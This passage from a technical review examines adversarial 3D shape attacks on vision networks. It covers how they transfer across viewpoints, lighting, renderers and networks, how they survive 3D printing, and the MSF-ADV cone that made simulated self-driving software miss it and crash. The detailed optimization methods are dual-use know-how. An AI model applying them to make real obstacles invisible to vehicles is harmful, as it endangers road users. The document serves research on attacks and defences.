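If Liu's views instead came from a narrow range, the gap must have other causes. A limit of 0.002 would have left the optimizer less room to find a shape that works from five cameras. Because Liu's attack can stop as soon as the label changes, the wrong label may also lead by only a small margin, which a slight turn of the camera can reverse. Xiao's search usually produces a larger margin. The surface colours of Liu's models also give the classifier evidence of the true class from every side.

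### Moving the camera and moving the light

The shading formula suggests why changing the viewpoint weakens an attack that alters a mesh's shape. This explanation is a deduction from the formula, and neither group tested it directly.

Lambertian shading doesn't depend on the camera. If a photographer walks round the aeroplane while it is parked in the sun, a triangle that the attack has tilted to make it 10% darker will be 10% darker in every photograph that shows it. As long as the light stays fixed relative to the object, the attack therefore has the same effect as painting a faint grey pattern on the surface, apart from the small shifts in the vertices.

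Even so, the pictures change in three ways as the photographer moves:

- **Different triangles come into view.** On a sphere, a turn of 30° hides a sixth of the surface that was visible and reveals an equal area on the other side. If no attack camera saw the new area, the optimizer had no reason to put a useful pattern there.
- **The pattern moves and changes shape.** A triangle that faced the camera directly shrinks to 87% of its former area in the picture after a turn of 30°, while one that was at 60° to the camera may disappear or grow by 73%. Even a turn of 1° moves the middle of a sphere 150 pixels wide by about 1.3 pixels. That is half the height of a triangle in a mesh of 10,000 vertices, enough to change which pixels a fine pattern falls on.
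- **Other vertices form the outline.** If the attack relied on a small notch in the silhouette, the notch may lie in front of the fuselage from the next position, where it no longer changes the outline.

If the aeroplane turns while the sun stays still, the pattern changes too. Suppose the attack has tilted a triangle 5.7° to the west on a flat panel that faces straight up, and there is no ambient light. With the sun 45° from the vertical in the west, the triangle is about 9% brighter than the panel around it. With the sun at the same height in the east, it is about 10% darker. With the sun directly overhead, the difference is only 0.5%. A light patch therefore becomes dark when the aeroplane turns round, or when morning becomes afternoon, whereas a patch of lighter grey paint would stay lighter under any white light.

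An attacker can prepare for changes in lighting by including different lights in D, but the same tilt of a surface can brighten it under one light and darken it under another. If the sun is equally likely to be in the east or the west, these effects nearly cancel on average. The attacker would then have to find a pattern that fools the network both as it is and with light and dark swapped, or use the object's outline, which doesn't depend on the light.

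The best available evidence for separating the causes is Liu's comparison of shape and lighting attacks. Changing the lighting, like moving vertices, gives each triangle a new colour that is the same from every camera, yet the lighting attack carried over to far more views than the shape attack. Moving the camera alone therefore does not defeat an attack that works through shading.

A change in lighting affects every side of the object, including those the attack camera can't see, and it varies smoothly with the direction the surface faces. Displacements produce a finer pattern, mostly on the visible side. Either difference could explain why altered lighting carries over better to new viewpoints. The lighting attack may also have been stronger. Lighting coefficients and vertex positions have different units, so they can't be compared directly, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much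 each attack changed the pictures. Xiao and colleagues describe Liu's lighting changes as visible.

The outline is unlikely to be the main cause in Liu's test, because their renderer doesn't provide a derivative for it. It may have mattered more in Xiao's test, because the Neural Mesh Renderer does provide one.

There is less evidence about the effect of lighting. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the light moved with the camera in their multi-view test. If it did, the falling success rates reflect changes in shading as well as in viewpoint. They also ran the test only for shape changes. The same test with colour changes would have shown how well a painted pattern survives the same camera movements. The multi-view results of Huang and colleagues can't fill this gap because their attack changes shape and colour together.

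In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could copy the shading of an adversarial mesh onto the pristine mesh as paint and render both from new camera angles. If the classifier stopped giving both meshes the wrong label at the same angles, the outline and displaced surface would not be needed to explain why the attack failed. Researchers could then keep the camera still and move the light, which should weaken the attack on the adversarial mesh but not on the painted copy.

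### Moving the camera as a defence

If an adversarial object works only from some positions, a robot can defend itself by looking from a different one. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called REIN-EAD. One network combines the current image with information from earlier ones, and another chooses where to move the camera next. The system learns by trial and error, with a reward for each move that makes the prediction more accurate.

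The tests of the REIN-EAD defence used scanned 3D objects from 176 classes and a camera that could move 90° to either side and from level with the object to directly above it. One of the attacks, MeshAdv, uses gradients from a differentiable renderer, averaged over 128 sampled views. It changes the colours in a patch that covers 20% of the object's bounding box in the front view, and doesn't move any vertices despite its name. The attack succeeded on 96.19% of objects without a defence and on 4.34% with REIN-EAD. When the attacker designed the patch with the defence in mind, the rate rose to 28.96%, well below the 45.08% for the best of the other defences.

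Those figures therefore apply to paint, and Yang and colleagues did not test adversarial geometry. The nearest case is one of their failures, a partly eaten apple with an adversarial patch. The system remained uncertain about the apple however the camera moved, which they attribute to the combination of the patch and the bite's effect on the shape. But the bite was ordinary damage, and its shape was not optimized.

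One of their face recognition experiments suggests that optimizing over several views helps an attack survive camera movement. They let the camera move at random and combined the pictures, which reduced the success of a patch attack designed for a single view from 100% to about 4%. An attack designed for 3D viewpoints up to 15° to either side still succeeded 77% of the time, and only the full system, which chooses its own views, reduced that to about 7%.

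The same probably holds for shapes. Liu's results suggest that a small step to the side would defeat most meshes made for a single camera. Against a mesh made for 15 views between 35° and 70°, on which Xiao's attack still reached 74%, the robot would do better to leave that range. However, an altered shape could be harder to escape than a patch. A patch leaves most of the object untouched, so the camera can look for a clean side, but an attacker can move vertices on every side of a mesh.

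## Transfer to other renderers and other networks

An attacker who can't get gradients from the target renderer, camera or network has to optimize the mesh on substitutes. The substitute renderer is usually fast and simple, and the substitute network is one whose weights the attacker can download. Either substitution can make the attack fail, and researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

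### What a simple renderer gets wrong

Photorealistic renderers approximate the rendering equation, which Liu and colleagues also take as the starting point for their simpler renderer. For a surface that gives off no light of its own, it is

u_o(p, ω_o) = ∫ f_r(p, ω_i, ω_o) u_i(p, ω_i) (ω_i · n) dω_i

The left side is the light leaving point p in the direction ω_o, towards the camera. The integral adds up the light u_i arriving from every direction ω_i, weighted by f_r, which describes how the material reflects light, and by the cosine of the angle between ω_i and the normal n.

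The simple renderers that Liu's group and Xiao's group used model only light that arrives directly from a source. A photorealistic renderer such as Mitsuba also accounts for shadows and for light reflected from other surfaces.

These effects can change brightness more than the attack does. Where the fuselage rises vertically from the wing, it blocks half of the ambient light that would reach the wing there, but reflects some light back. If both surfaces reflect half the light they receive, the ambient light near the joint drops by a third. By comparison, tilting a triangle by 5.7° with the light at 45° changes its brightness by about 10%.

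The optimizer also adapts the mesh to the way the first renderer draws. In the Neural Mesh Renderer, each triangle has one flat colour with a sharp border. Many other renderers blend the normals of neighbouring triangles to make a coarse mesh look smooth, which would soften a pattern that relies on those borders. Renderers can also differ in how they convert light into pixel values. The usual conversion for computer screens turns a light level of 0.5 into a pixel value of about 0.74, and a 10% drop in light from that level into a drop of less than 5% in pixel value. If only the second renderer applies this conversion, the pattern loses about half its contrast.

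The approximate gradients of the Neural Mesh Renderer matter less here. They can lead the search in a poor direction, but an attack counts as a success only if the network mislabels a rendered image. That image comes from the same renderer, however, so the attack may not work with a different one.

### *MeshAdv* in Mitsuba

Xiao and colleagues used Mitsuba to render the meshes from their fixed-view attacks, with the same camera and lighting settings. They gave each new picture to the network that its mesh had fooled. The table gives the share of pictures that received any wrong label, grouped by the target class of the original attack.

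| Target of the original attack | DenseNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| Bicycle | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| Boat | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Bottle | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| Chair | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| Dining table | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Sofa | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| Average | 59.8% | 60.9% |

In the first renderer, almost all of these meshes received the label the attacker chose. In Mitsuba, about 60% still received some wrong label, but Xiao and colleagues report that the success rate for the attacker's chosen label was low except for some categories.

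One would expect this gap if a new renderer slightly changes all the network's scores. Suppose an attack on the aeroplane ends with raw scores of 9 for "bicycle", 8 for "warplane" and 7 for "airliner". If the new renderer lowers the bicycle score to 7.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the label becomes "warplane". The targeted attack has failed, but the network still misclassifies the aeroplane. The correct label would return only if the change put "airliner" above every other class.

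### How many of the errors came from the renderer?

The 60% figure lacks a control because Xiao and colleagues report no accuracy for the unmodified meshes in Mitsuba. They kept only pictures that both networks classified correctly, but they made those pictures with the Neural Mesh Renderer. The networks may have classified some of them correctly by a narrow margin, and a new shadow in Mitsuba could then have changed the label without any attack.

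Their table shows that the displacements, and not only the renderer, caused a substantial share of the errors. The meshes aimed at "bicycle" started as the six other classes, and so did the meshes aimed at "chair", so the two groups share five starting classes. If only the renderer mattered, the error rates for those five would not depend on the target. With equal numbers of pictures per class, the two groups' overall error rates could then differ by at most one sixth, or 17 percentage points. On Inception-v3 they differ by 51 points. On DenseNet, the highest and lowest rates in the table differ by 33 points.

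The lowest rates also suggest an upper limit on the errors caused by the renderer alone. A displacement aimed at "chair" should rarely correct a wrong label, so for the six classes other than chair, the pristine meshes would probably have had error rates of at most 37% on DenseNet and 32% on Inception-v3. These limits are high enough to leave the true effect of the attack quite uncertain. Rendering the pristine meshes in Mitsuba would have resolved this uncertainty.

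### Deformed cars in two renderers

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) optimized its attacks in PyTorch3D and, as a control, tested them in Cycles, Blender's photorealistic renderer.

They first measured the detectors' average precision on the unaltered cars, a score that rises as a detector finds more cars and falls with false alarms. For three detectors trained on real aerial photographs, the change from PyTorch3D to Blender lowered the score from 94.8% to 91.2% (RetinaNet) and from 93.3% to 81.7% (Faster R-CNN), and left it at about 95.5% for YOLOv5. The backgrounds changed too, so the renderer may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop ranged from almost nothing to about 12 points depending on the network, which makes it hard to guess the missing baseline in *MeshAdv*.

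To score an attack, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues rendered every scene with the original cars and again with the altered ones, keeping everything else the same. Suppose a detector finds 100 of the original cars and misses 85 of those after the attack, but also finds 5 altered cars whose originals it had missed. The score is (85 − 5)/100, or 80%. Cars that the detector misses in both pictures don't count.

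Their shape attack applies the same displacement map to every car. It pushes vertices outwards from the car's centre, keeps the car symmetrical, and doesn't change its colours. At the setting they chose as the best compromise between success and practicality, a vertex can move by up to 40% of the car's width, or 72 centimetres on a car 1.8 metres wide. The attack scored 89.82% in PyTorch3D and 78.86% in Blender, averaged over three detectors.

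This attack kept much more of its success than *MeshAdv* did, probably because it relies on changing the car's outline. The aerial photographs have a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a car is about 14 pixels wide and a 72-centimetre bulge covers about 6 pixels. Fine ripples would be invisible at that scale, so the attack has to alter the car's outline and proportions. The outline is the same in any renderer if the cameras match, whereas shading depends on how each renderer handles light.

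The success rate of the strongest colour attack fell from 95.77% in PyTorch3D to 70.02% in Blender, the photorealistic renderer. The paper concludes that shape-only attacks are less effective than unrestricted colour attacks, but in its own Blender results the shape-only attacks were more effective.

However, the attacked detectors were trained only on PyTorch3D images, which made them fragile in Blender. An unoptimized random colour pattern scored 3.16% in PyTorch3D and 20.24% in Blender. The random controls changed only colour, so some of the 78.86% may be what any deformation of that size would achieve. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues call the deformations impractical because such a car would be expensive to build and hard to drive.

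### A scene with unknown camera and lights

In the Mitsuba test, the attacker knew the exact camera and lighting settings. Xiao and colleagues also proposed a procedure for an attacker who has only a picture I′ from the photorealistic renderer, the object's original mesh S, and its outline M in that picture. This attacker doesn't know the renderer or the scene settings, but still needs the network's gradients.

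1. **Fit the camera.** The simple renderer draws the silhouette of S, and the optimizer adjusts the camera P to minimize ‖R_mask(S; P, L) − M‖², the mismatch between the two outlines.
2. **Fit the lights.** With the estimated camera P_est fixed, the optimizer adjusts the lights L to minimize ‖M ∘ (R(S; P_est, L) − I′)‖². Multiplying by M restricts the comparison to the object's own pixels.
3. **Alter the mesh.** The attack runs in the simple renderer with the estimated settings. At the same time, the program makes small random changes to the camera, the lights and the object's position.
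4. **Test the result.** The photorealistic renderer draws the original scene with the adversarial mesh in place of the pristine one.

The first step can give an ambiguous result. For example, a symmetrical aeroplane seen from far away has the same outline from directly in front and directly behind, so the fit may need a reasonable first guess.

In the second step, Xiao and colleagues fitted five distant lights and an ambient light, fewer than 30 numbers in all. The fitted lights can differ from the real ones as long as they shade the object in roughly the same way. But the simple renderer can't cast shadows, so the only way to imitate one is to dim or redirect the lights, which also changes the shading elsewhere on the object.

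The random changes in the third step are a narrow form of expectation over transformation. They compensate for errors in the first two steps by penalizing meshes that work only with the exact values estimated there. Xiao and colleagues also continued each attack until the network chose the target with high confidence, which leaves room for confidence to drop when the renderer changes.

They tested the procedure on two scenes. The first showed an airliner outdoors under a bright sky, and replacing it with the adversarial mesh changed the label to "hammerhead", the attacker's target. In the second, they put the Stanford Bunny in a furnished room and altered it until the detector missed the leftmost chair, both in the simple renderer and in Mitsuba. As a control, they rendered the room with the unaltered bunny.

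The airliner received the chosen label even though targeted attacks transferred poorly in the larger test. The random changes and the confidence margin may explain the difference. The choice of target may also have helped, since a hammerhead shark, with its long body and parts that stick out at the sides, looks more like an aeroplane than a sofa does. Two successes without a count of attempts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart or to estimate how often the procedure works.

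### From one network to another

An attacker who has the right renderer may still lack access to the target network. Attackers usually make the mesh for another network that they have and hope the target shares its weaknesses, which is plausible when both were trained on the same photographs. Liu and colleagues tested this with 5,000 adversarial examples made for ResNet. The table shows how often these examples fooled four networks that were not used to make them.

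| Network | Altered shape | Altered lighting |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| AlexNet | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| VGG | 58.9% | 65.0% |
| DenseNet | 40.1% | 43.5% |

These figures are much higher than the 0.6% to 3.6% that Liu and colleagues report for altered shapes seen from new viewpoints. The tests differed, but the comparison suggests that switching networks reduces an attack's success less than moving the camera does, at least when the new network is given exactly the same image.

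This experiment also lacks a control, because Liu and colleagues don't report how accurately these four networks classify the unaltered pictures. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which have the highest rates in the table, mislabel about four in ten ordinary ImageNet test photographs, more than VGG or DenseNet. Rendered objects on unfamiliar backgrounds are probably even harder to classify, so some of the 70% may be pictures that AlexNet would have mislabeled anyway.

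The lighting column supports this suspicion. Changing the light and moving vertices alter a picture in very different ways, yet the two rates for each network are within 11 points of each other, and both are much lower for DenseNet than for the weaker networks. The rates seem to depend more on the network than on the kind of attack. Differences in the networks' ordinary error rates would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in robustness.

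Optimizing against several networks at once is a common way to improve transfer. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did this with three detectors, weighting the losses so that none dominated. But they tested the altered cars on the same three detectors, so their results show transfer between renderers but not to an unseen network. Liu and colleagues changed only the network, and Xiao and colleagues changed only the renderer, to Mitsuba. An attacker without access to the target network or renderer would face both changes at once, and would probably succeed less often than in either test.

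### The lack of tests on current networks

The networks attacked in these tests are all old: AlexNet dates from 2012, and the newest, YOLOv5, from 2020. There appear to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 that use rendered images of a mesh altered only in shape against a vision transformer, a current object detector or a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. In 2024, Hull and colleagues listed vision transformers among the targets for future research.

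The closest result in their survey comes from *ViewFool*, an attack that searches for camera angles from which a network misclassifies an unaltered object. They report that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was more robust to this attack than ResNet-50. Changing the viewpoint alters an object's outline and visible surfaces, as moving its vertices does, so the transformer might also be more robust to altered meshes. However, it could still fail on a surface optimized against it.

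Recent attacks on newer kinds of model mostly change an object's colour. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a differentiable renderer to optimize the paint on a car without changing its mesh. *Tex3D* (2026) also changes only an object's surface pattern to attack vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

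Two other papers attack through shape without rendering a mesh. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) moves points in a point cloud that goes straight into the model, so camera, light and shading play no part. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) optimizes flat outlines, each described by a Fourier series (a sum of waves) and filled in with a differentiable formula that computes whether a pixel lies inside the curve. Covering a small but critical part of a picture with such a shape was enough to cause a misclassification. An outline can therefore fool a network without help from colour or shading, but a flat shape doesn't have to stay recognizable as an object, as an adversarial mesh of an aeroplane does.

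Liu's and Xiao's percentages therefore can't be used as estimates for current systems. A newer network that classifies photographs more accurately would make fewer of the ordinary errors mixed into those figures, but higher accuracy alone does not protect it against an attacker who has its gradients.

### Optimizing on photorealistic images

An attacker could avoid the change of renderer by using photorealistic images from the start. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) presents UNDREAM, a program that does this for attacks that change colour. It combines Unreal Engine 5, a game engine that draws realistic scenes but provides no gradients, with Mitsuba, whose current version provides them.

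At each step, Unreal Engine draws realistic pictures of the scene, with its weather, lights and moving objects, and the network under attack processes them. UNDREAM computes the derivative of the loss on these pictures with respect to each pixel and passes it to Mitsuba, which holds a copy of the object seen from the same camera position. Mitsuba uses this copy to work out how the object's surface colours should change, and the updated colours go back into Unreal Engine for the next picture.

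UNDREAM alters an object's texture, the image wrapped around it, and does not move its vertices. When Phute and colleagues write of optimizing objects of arbitrary shape, they mean that the user can supply any mesh, such as a ball, a bin, a car or an umbrella, and UNDREAM will recolour it.

They tested it on DETR, a detector that combines a ResNet with a transformer. With no limit on the colour change, classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5%. Average precision fell from 100% to 14.3% according to their table, or 6.9% according to their text. These results show that the connection between the two programs works for colour, but they are not evidence about shape.

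Mitsuba can also compute derivatives for vertex positions, so the method should be simple to extend to shape, except that errors in the copy's lighting would matter more. For colour, the copy mainly has to show which part of the texture each pixel displays. If its lighting is too dim, the derivative shrinks but usually keeps the right sign. For a vertex, the sign depends on the light's direction, so a copy with the sun on the wrong side would push vertices the wrong way.

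The conversion steps that Phute and colleagues list transfer the positions of the camera and the objects, but not the lights. An attack on shape would need to match the lights too. In its attack on colour, *Tex3D* already matches both lighting and geometry between MuJoCo, the physics simulator that draws the background, and Nvdiffrast, the differentiable renderer that draws the object.

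## Printed objects altered in shape alone

All the *MeshAdv* results, including the tests in Mitsuba, come from rendered images. Xiao and colleagues did not print an altered mesh and photograph it. To fool a camera on a street, an attacker has to make the object, and both printing and photographing it can remove detail that the attack needs.

### From a mesh to a photograph

The grey aeroplane's mesh spans 2 units, so in a print 20 centimetres wide, a displacement of 0.001 units would be 0.1 millimetres. Desktop printers that lay down melted plastic usually build objects in layers 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres thick. Even the limit of 0.002 that Liu and colleagues used in one test would be only 0.2 millimetres, about one layer.

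Printing in layers 0.2 millimetres thick can erase a small tilt. In a mesh of 10,000 vertices, lifting one corner of a typical triangle by 0.2 millimetres should tilt it by 3.5°. If the triangle lies on top of the wing, the printer makes two level terraces with a single step between them. The terraces have the same normal as the unaltered wing, so most of the intended change in shading is lost when the wing is seen from above. The printer can follow a small sideways displacement more closely on a steep surface such as the tail fin, because the layers there only have to shift sideways.

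Random printing errors should do less harm, because random displacements affect a network much less than optimized ones. A larger print also helps, because layer thickness does not grow with the object. On an aeroplane 2 metres wide, a displacement of 0.002 would be 2 millimetres.

The finish and colour of the plastic affect how the object looks on camera, even if the attacker changes only its shape. Printing in layers leaves fine ridges, and sanding them off may also remove the attacker's displacements. Light enters pale plastic and leaves it a short distance away, which blurs the shading of small bumps. Dark plastic reflects so little light that camera noise can hide a faint pattern, and glossy plastic adds highlights.

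Under real light, the finished print has shadows and reflections that simple renderers omit. The camera adjusts the exposure, reduces noise, sharpens edges and compresses the picture. Noise reduction tends to smooth away faint, fine patterns, while sharpening can exaggerate them. Someone also has to place the object at roughly the angle for which the attacker optimized it, because a turn of a few degrees can defeat the attack.

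### A shape that hides from two sensors

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the most complete test of printed shapes. Its lead authors include Xiao and Yang, who also worked on *MeshAdv*. They attacked self-driving software that combines a camera with LiDAR, which is called multi-sensor fusion. Designers of such systems assume that if an attacker fools one sensor, the other will still detect the obstacle. The attack, MSF-ADV, moves the vertices of a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car until the networks for both sensors fail to detect it.

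Cao and colleagues deliberately did not change the object's colours, arguing that doing so would make it more conspicuous and would be hard to reproduce accurately in a print. An odd shape is easier to explain, since real traffic cones are often dented or broken.

The attack minimizes

E[L_a + λ L_r]

while no vertex moves further than ε along any axis. L_a measures how confidently the networks detect the object, and L_r keeps the shape printable. The average E covers random positions from 5 to 35 metres ahead of the car and up to 0.3 metres to either side, with turns of up to 5° either way. The attacker knows both networks and has recorded camera images and LiDAR points on the road in question.

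The Neural Mesh Renderer simulates the camera by drawing the object into a recorded photograph of the road. The mesh is stored in the LiDAR's coordinates, and a calibration matrix measured on the car converts them to the camera's, so both sensors always receive the same shape in the same place.

**The LiDAR model.** Each laser pulse travels along a known direction r from the sensor's position o. If it hits a triangle with corner v₁ and normal n, the distance it travels is

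s = ((v₁ − o) · n) / (r · n)

and the sensor records the point o + s r. This formula has a derivative with respect to the triangle's corners, so the error can pass from a recorded point back to the vertices. If a surface facing the sensor moves 2 centimetres closer, the point moves 2 centimetres closer too. If the pulse arrives at 60° to the normal, the same move along the normal shifts the point by 4 centimetres. As with pixels at a silhouette, the formula does not cover a pulse that slips past the edge of the object and hits something behind it.

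Many LiDAR detectors divide space into box-shaped cells and use a few summary values for each cell, such as the number of points or their average height, rather than the points themselves. A small move usually leaves a point in the same cell, so the count does not change and its gradient is zero.

Cao and colleagues replace this yes-or-no answer with a degree of membership. For a point at (u, v, w) and a cell with its centre at (u_m, v_m, w_m) and sides L, W and H, it is

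(1 − d_u/L)(1 − d_v/W)(1 − d_w/H)

The simplest choice for d_u is the distance |u − u_m|, and likewise for the other two axes. Take a cell with sides of 1 and its centre at (1, 1, 0), and a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1). The point is inside the cell, but its membership is only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. An optimizer using this value would be working on a blurred version of the detector's input. They therefore use a steeper function:

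d_u = L/2 + (L/2) tanh(μ(|u − u_m| − L/2))

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When μ is large, d_u is close to 0 inside the cell and close to L outside it, so the membership in the example is almost exactly 1. The program adds up the memberships of all the points to get a differentiable count, from which it derives the other summary values.

The choice of μ mattered more than any other setting they varied. In a test on 20 scenes, the attack always succeeded at μ = 100, but only 75% of the time at 10 and 60% at 1,000. This is probably because, at 100, the gradient is strong only within about 2 centimetres of a cell's border (assuming coordinates in metres), which is also their usual limit on displacements. The gradient is therefore strong for roughly the points that the attack can push across a border. At 1,000 it is strong only within about 2 millimetres, and at 10 the counts become inaccurate.

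The tests used networks from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems that merge camera and LiDAR detections by fixed rules. These rules have no useful gradient, so the detection loss L_a leaves them out and sums the confidence scores from the camera and LiDAR networks. This is enough because no fusion rule can recover an object that neither network detects.

### Making the mesh printable

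The printability term L_r contains the same Laplacian loss on displacements as *MeshAdv*. It also penalizes any change in the height of the object's lowest point, to keep the optimizer from sinking part of the cone below the road. An optional last step merges vertices to simplify the mesh, which changes the list of faces.

The table shows the effect on traffic cones. The second column gives the share of triangles that cut through other triangles. Lower curvature means a smoother surface, and the unaltered cone has an average curvature of 0.72.

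| Measure used | Intersecting triangles | Average curvature | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 1.68 | 100% |
| Laplacian loss | 14.4% | 0.69 | 100% |
| Simplification | 39.0% | 1.42 | 90% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.67 | 92% |

The Laplacian loss made the surface as smooth as the original cone's without lowering the success rate. This may be because the hard limit ε, not the penalty, was the main constraint on the attack. Strengthening the penalty by raising λ from 20 to 200 did lower the success rate, to 65% in the 20-scene test. PreForm, a commercial program that prepares models for printing, accepted every mesh, even those in which most triangles intersected others. Such defects therefore need not prevent printing, although Cao and colleagues say they require a more precise and more expensive printer.

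### Results in rendered scenes

For each type of object, Cao and colleagues chose 100 scenes from KITTI, a collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from real roads. They drew the object 7 metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The software detected the unaltered object in every scene. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the altered one.

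With a limit of 2 centimetres per axis, the attack succeeded in all 100 scenes for both the cone and the bench, against each of two pairs of networks. For the toy car, tested against four pairs, the success rate was between 91% and 97%. About 75% of the toy cars made for one pair of networks also worked against the others.

These displacements are much larger than those in Liu's test. The next table gives the success rate for the 1-metre cone at smaller displacement limits, and converts each limit to the scale of a mesh spanning 2 units and of a print 15 centimetres tall.

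| Limit per axis | Success | On a mesh spanning 2 units | On a 15 cm print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 100% | 0.04 | 3 mm |
| 1 cm | 93% | 0.02 | 1.5 mm |
| 0.5 cm | 76% | 0.01 | 0.75 mm |

The usual limit is 20 times Liu's 0.002. On the 40-metre aeroplane, it would let a vertex move 80 centimetres along each axis. The optimizer used nearly all of this freedom. For the cone, the shifts along the three axes add up to 5.92 centimetres per vertex on average, out of a possible 6. (The paper gives the average straight-line distance as 3.28 centimetres, which is slightly too small to fit that sum. It should be at least 3.42.)

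The displacements may be this large because the attack also had to fool LiDAR. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, fooling point-cloud networks also took much larger displacements. Cao and colleagues do not report how small the displacements could be if the attack had to fool only the camera.

Roughness alone does not explain the results. Moving the vertices at random by a similar average distance made both networks miss the cone in only 8% of the scenes. A genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, reached 9% after trying 2,000 candidate shapes per scene, while the gradient attack needed no more than 1,000.

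They also tested other positions ahead of the car, up to 35 metres away and 0.1 metres to either side. Cones optimized for random positions succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with 80% for cones optimized for one position. Both rates are far higher than those in the *MeshAdv* viewpoint test, but the direction of view barely changes as a car approaches a cone along a straight lane. At 5 metres, a sideways shift of 0.1 metres changes it by about 1°.

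In a survey, 105 drivers looked at pictures of rendered cones. About 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, and the same share accepted the unaltered one. Fewer accepted two cones with ordinary damage, yet Apollo detected both. The networks can evidently detect some cones that look more damaged to people than the adversarial one does.

Cao and colleagues then placed the adversarial cone on a single-lane road in the LGSVL driving simulator and had Apollo drive towards it at 30 kilometres per hour. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped before the normal one in all 100. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame. The simulator renders images with the Unity game engine, so the attack also worked with a different renderer. The runs differed only slightly in timing and steering, so they are stronger evidence that the result is repeatable in this one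 situation than that the cone would work on other roads.

*3D Adversarial Object against MSF-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), an earlier demonstration by the same team, tests the sensors separately. In its videos, Apollo stops for the normal cone and drives into the altered one when it detects obstacles with only its camera. The result is the same with only LiDAR. The camera test is direct evidence that shape can fool the camera network without LiDAR involved, although it comes from one pair of simulated drives.

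### Results with printed objects

The team tested two kinds of print, and only one of the tests gives figures for a camera.

The first print was a full-size altered cube, 75 centimetres wide. A car with a roof-mounted LiDAR drove around it on a little-used road. Apollo's LiDAR network missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames, but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The box was a weaker control than an unaltered print would have been, because its material and finish may have differed from the cube's. Successive frames from one drive are also very similar, so they are not independent tests.

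The project website for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* lists a camera network for the road test and describes the cube as invisible to both sensors, but the paper reports only LiDAR results and explains that the team lost access to the car before it could test both sensors together. Even if a camera network missed the cube, this would be weak evidence that the altered shape fooled it without evidence that the network could recognize the plain box. *Demo* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the cube as looking like a strange rock, and a network trained on traffic might ignore rocks anyway.

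The second test used a laboratory model at a scale of 1 to 6.67. The team printed an altered and an unaltered traffic cone, each about 15 centimetres tall, with a stated precision of 0.38 millimetres. They made the road by printing a picture on sheets of A4 paper. They photographed the cones with an iPhone 8 Plus and scanned them with a small LiDAR, then scaled up the LiDAR points. The distance from the sensors to the cone was equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres at full scale. They placed each cone at the same 20 random positions.

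| | Newer LiDAR network | Older LiDAR network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cone detected | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Altered cone missed by both sensors | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Both columns use the same camera network. The attacker optimized the cone against the newer LiDAR network, so the second column also shows transfer to a network that the optimizer had not used.

The unaltered print is a good control because both cones came from the same process. The paper does not state their colour, but it reports no difference between them. If the attack used the usual limit, the displacements were up to 3 millimetres per axis, about eight times the printer's stated precision. Displacements of 0.002 would have been 0.15 millimetres, less than half that precision. The success of this print is therefore only weak evidence about whether the much finer changes in Liu's test would survive printing.

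Because success required both sensors to fail, the camera network must have missed the altered cone at 18 or more of the 20 positions. It is less clear how often it found the unaltered one. In their defence tests, Cao and colleagues count an object as detected if either sensor finds it. If they used the same rule here, the camera found the unaltered cone at no more than 16 positions, the total number of detections in the second column. The number could be much lower if LiDAR made most of those detections.

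According to the project website, in a video made with the same equipment, both sensors generally detect the normal cone, but neither ever detects the altered one. The altered shape therefore probably fooled the camera in real photographs, but there is no camera-only success rate to compare with the figures for rendered images.

The range of views was also narrow. The 20 positions lay within a square 6 centimetres wide, so the direction of view changed by about 4° to either side. The square was in the area where the networks detected the normal cone best. For its background, the optimizer had used images and LiDAR points from the same model road. The cone was also closer than the 7 metres at which a driver would need to start braking, so a test at a longer distance would have better represented the situation that causes a crash.

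Cao and colleagues do not compare photographs of the printed cone with renderings of the same mesh at the same 20 positions. That comparison would have shown how much of the attack's effect was lost to printing, lighting and the phone's image processing.

### Defences

A defence against MSF-ADV has to restore only one of the two sensors, because either can reveal the obstacle. Cao and colleagues first tried four ways of cleaning the input without retraining the networks: storing values with fewer bits, replacing each value with the median of its neighbourhood, compressing the image as a JPEG, and passing the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs it.

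Median smoothing worked best, reducing the attack's success on the traffic cone from 100% to 66% while the software still detected the normal cone every time. Stronger cleaning eventually made the attack more successful, because the networks could no longer detect any cone. An attacker who expects such cleaning can usually include it in the optimization, and the paper does not test that case.

They also retrained YOLOv3, the camera network in Autoware.AI, with pictures of altered benches added to its training data. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 69%, again without harming detection of the normal bench. The improvement must have come from the camera network, since nothing else had changed. Generating new adversarial benches during training lowered the success rate only to 95%. To save time, they used just two optimization steps for each bench, probably too few to produce strong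 examples.

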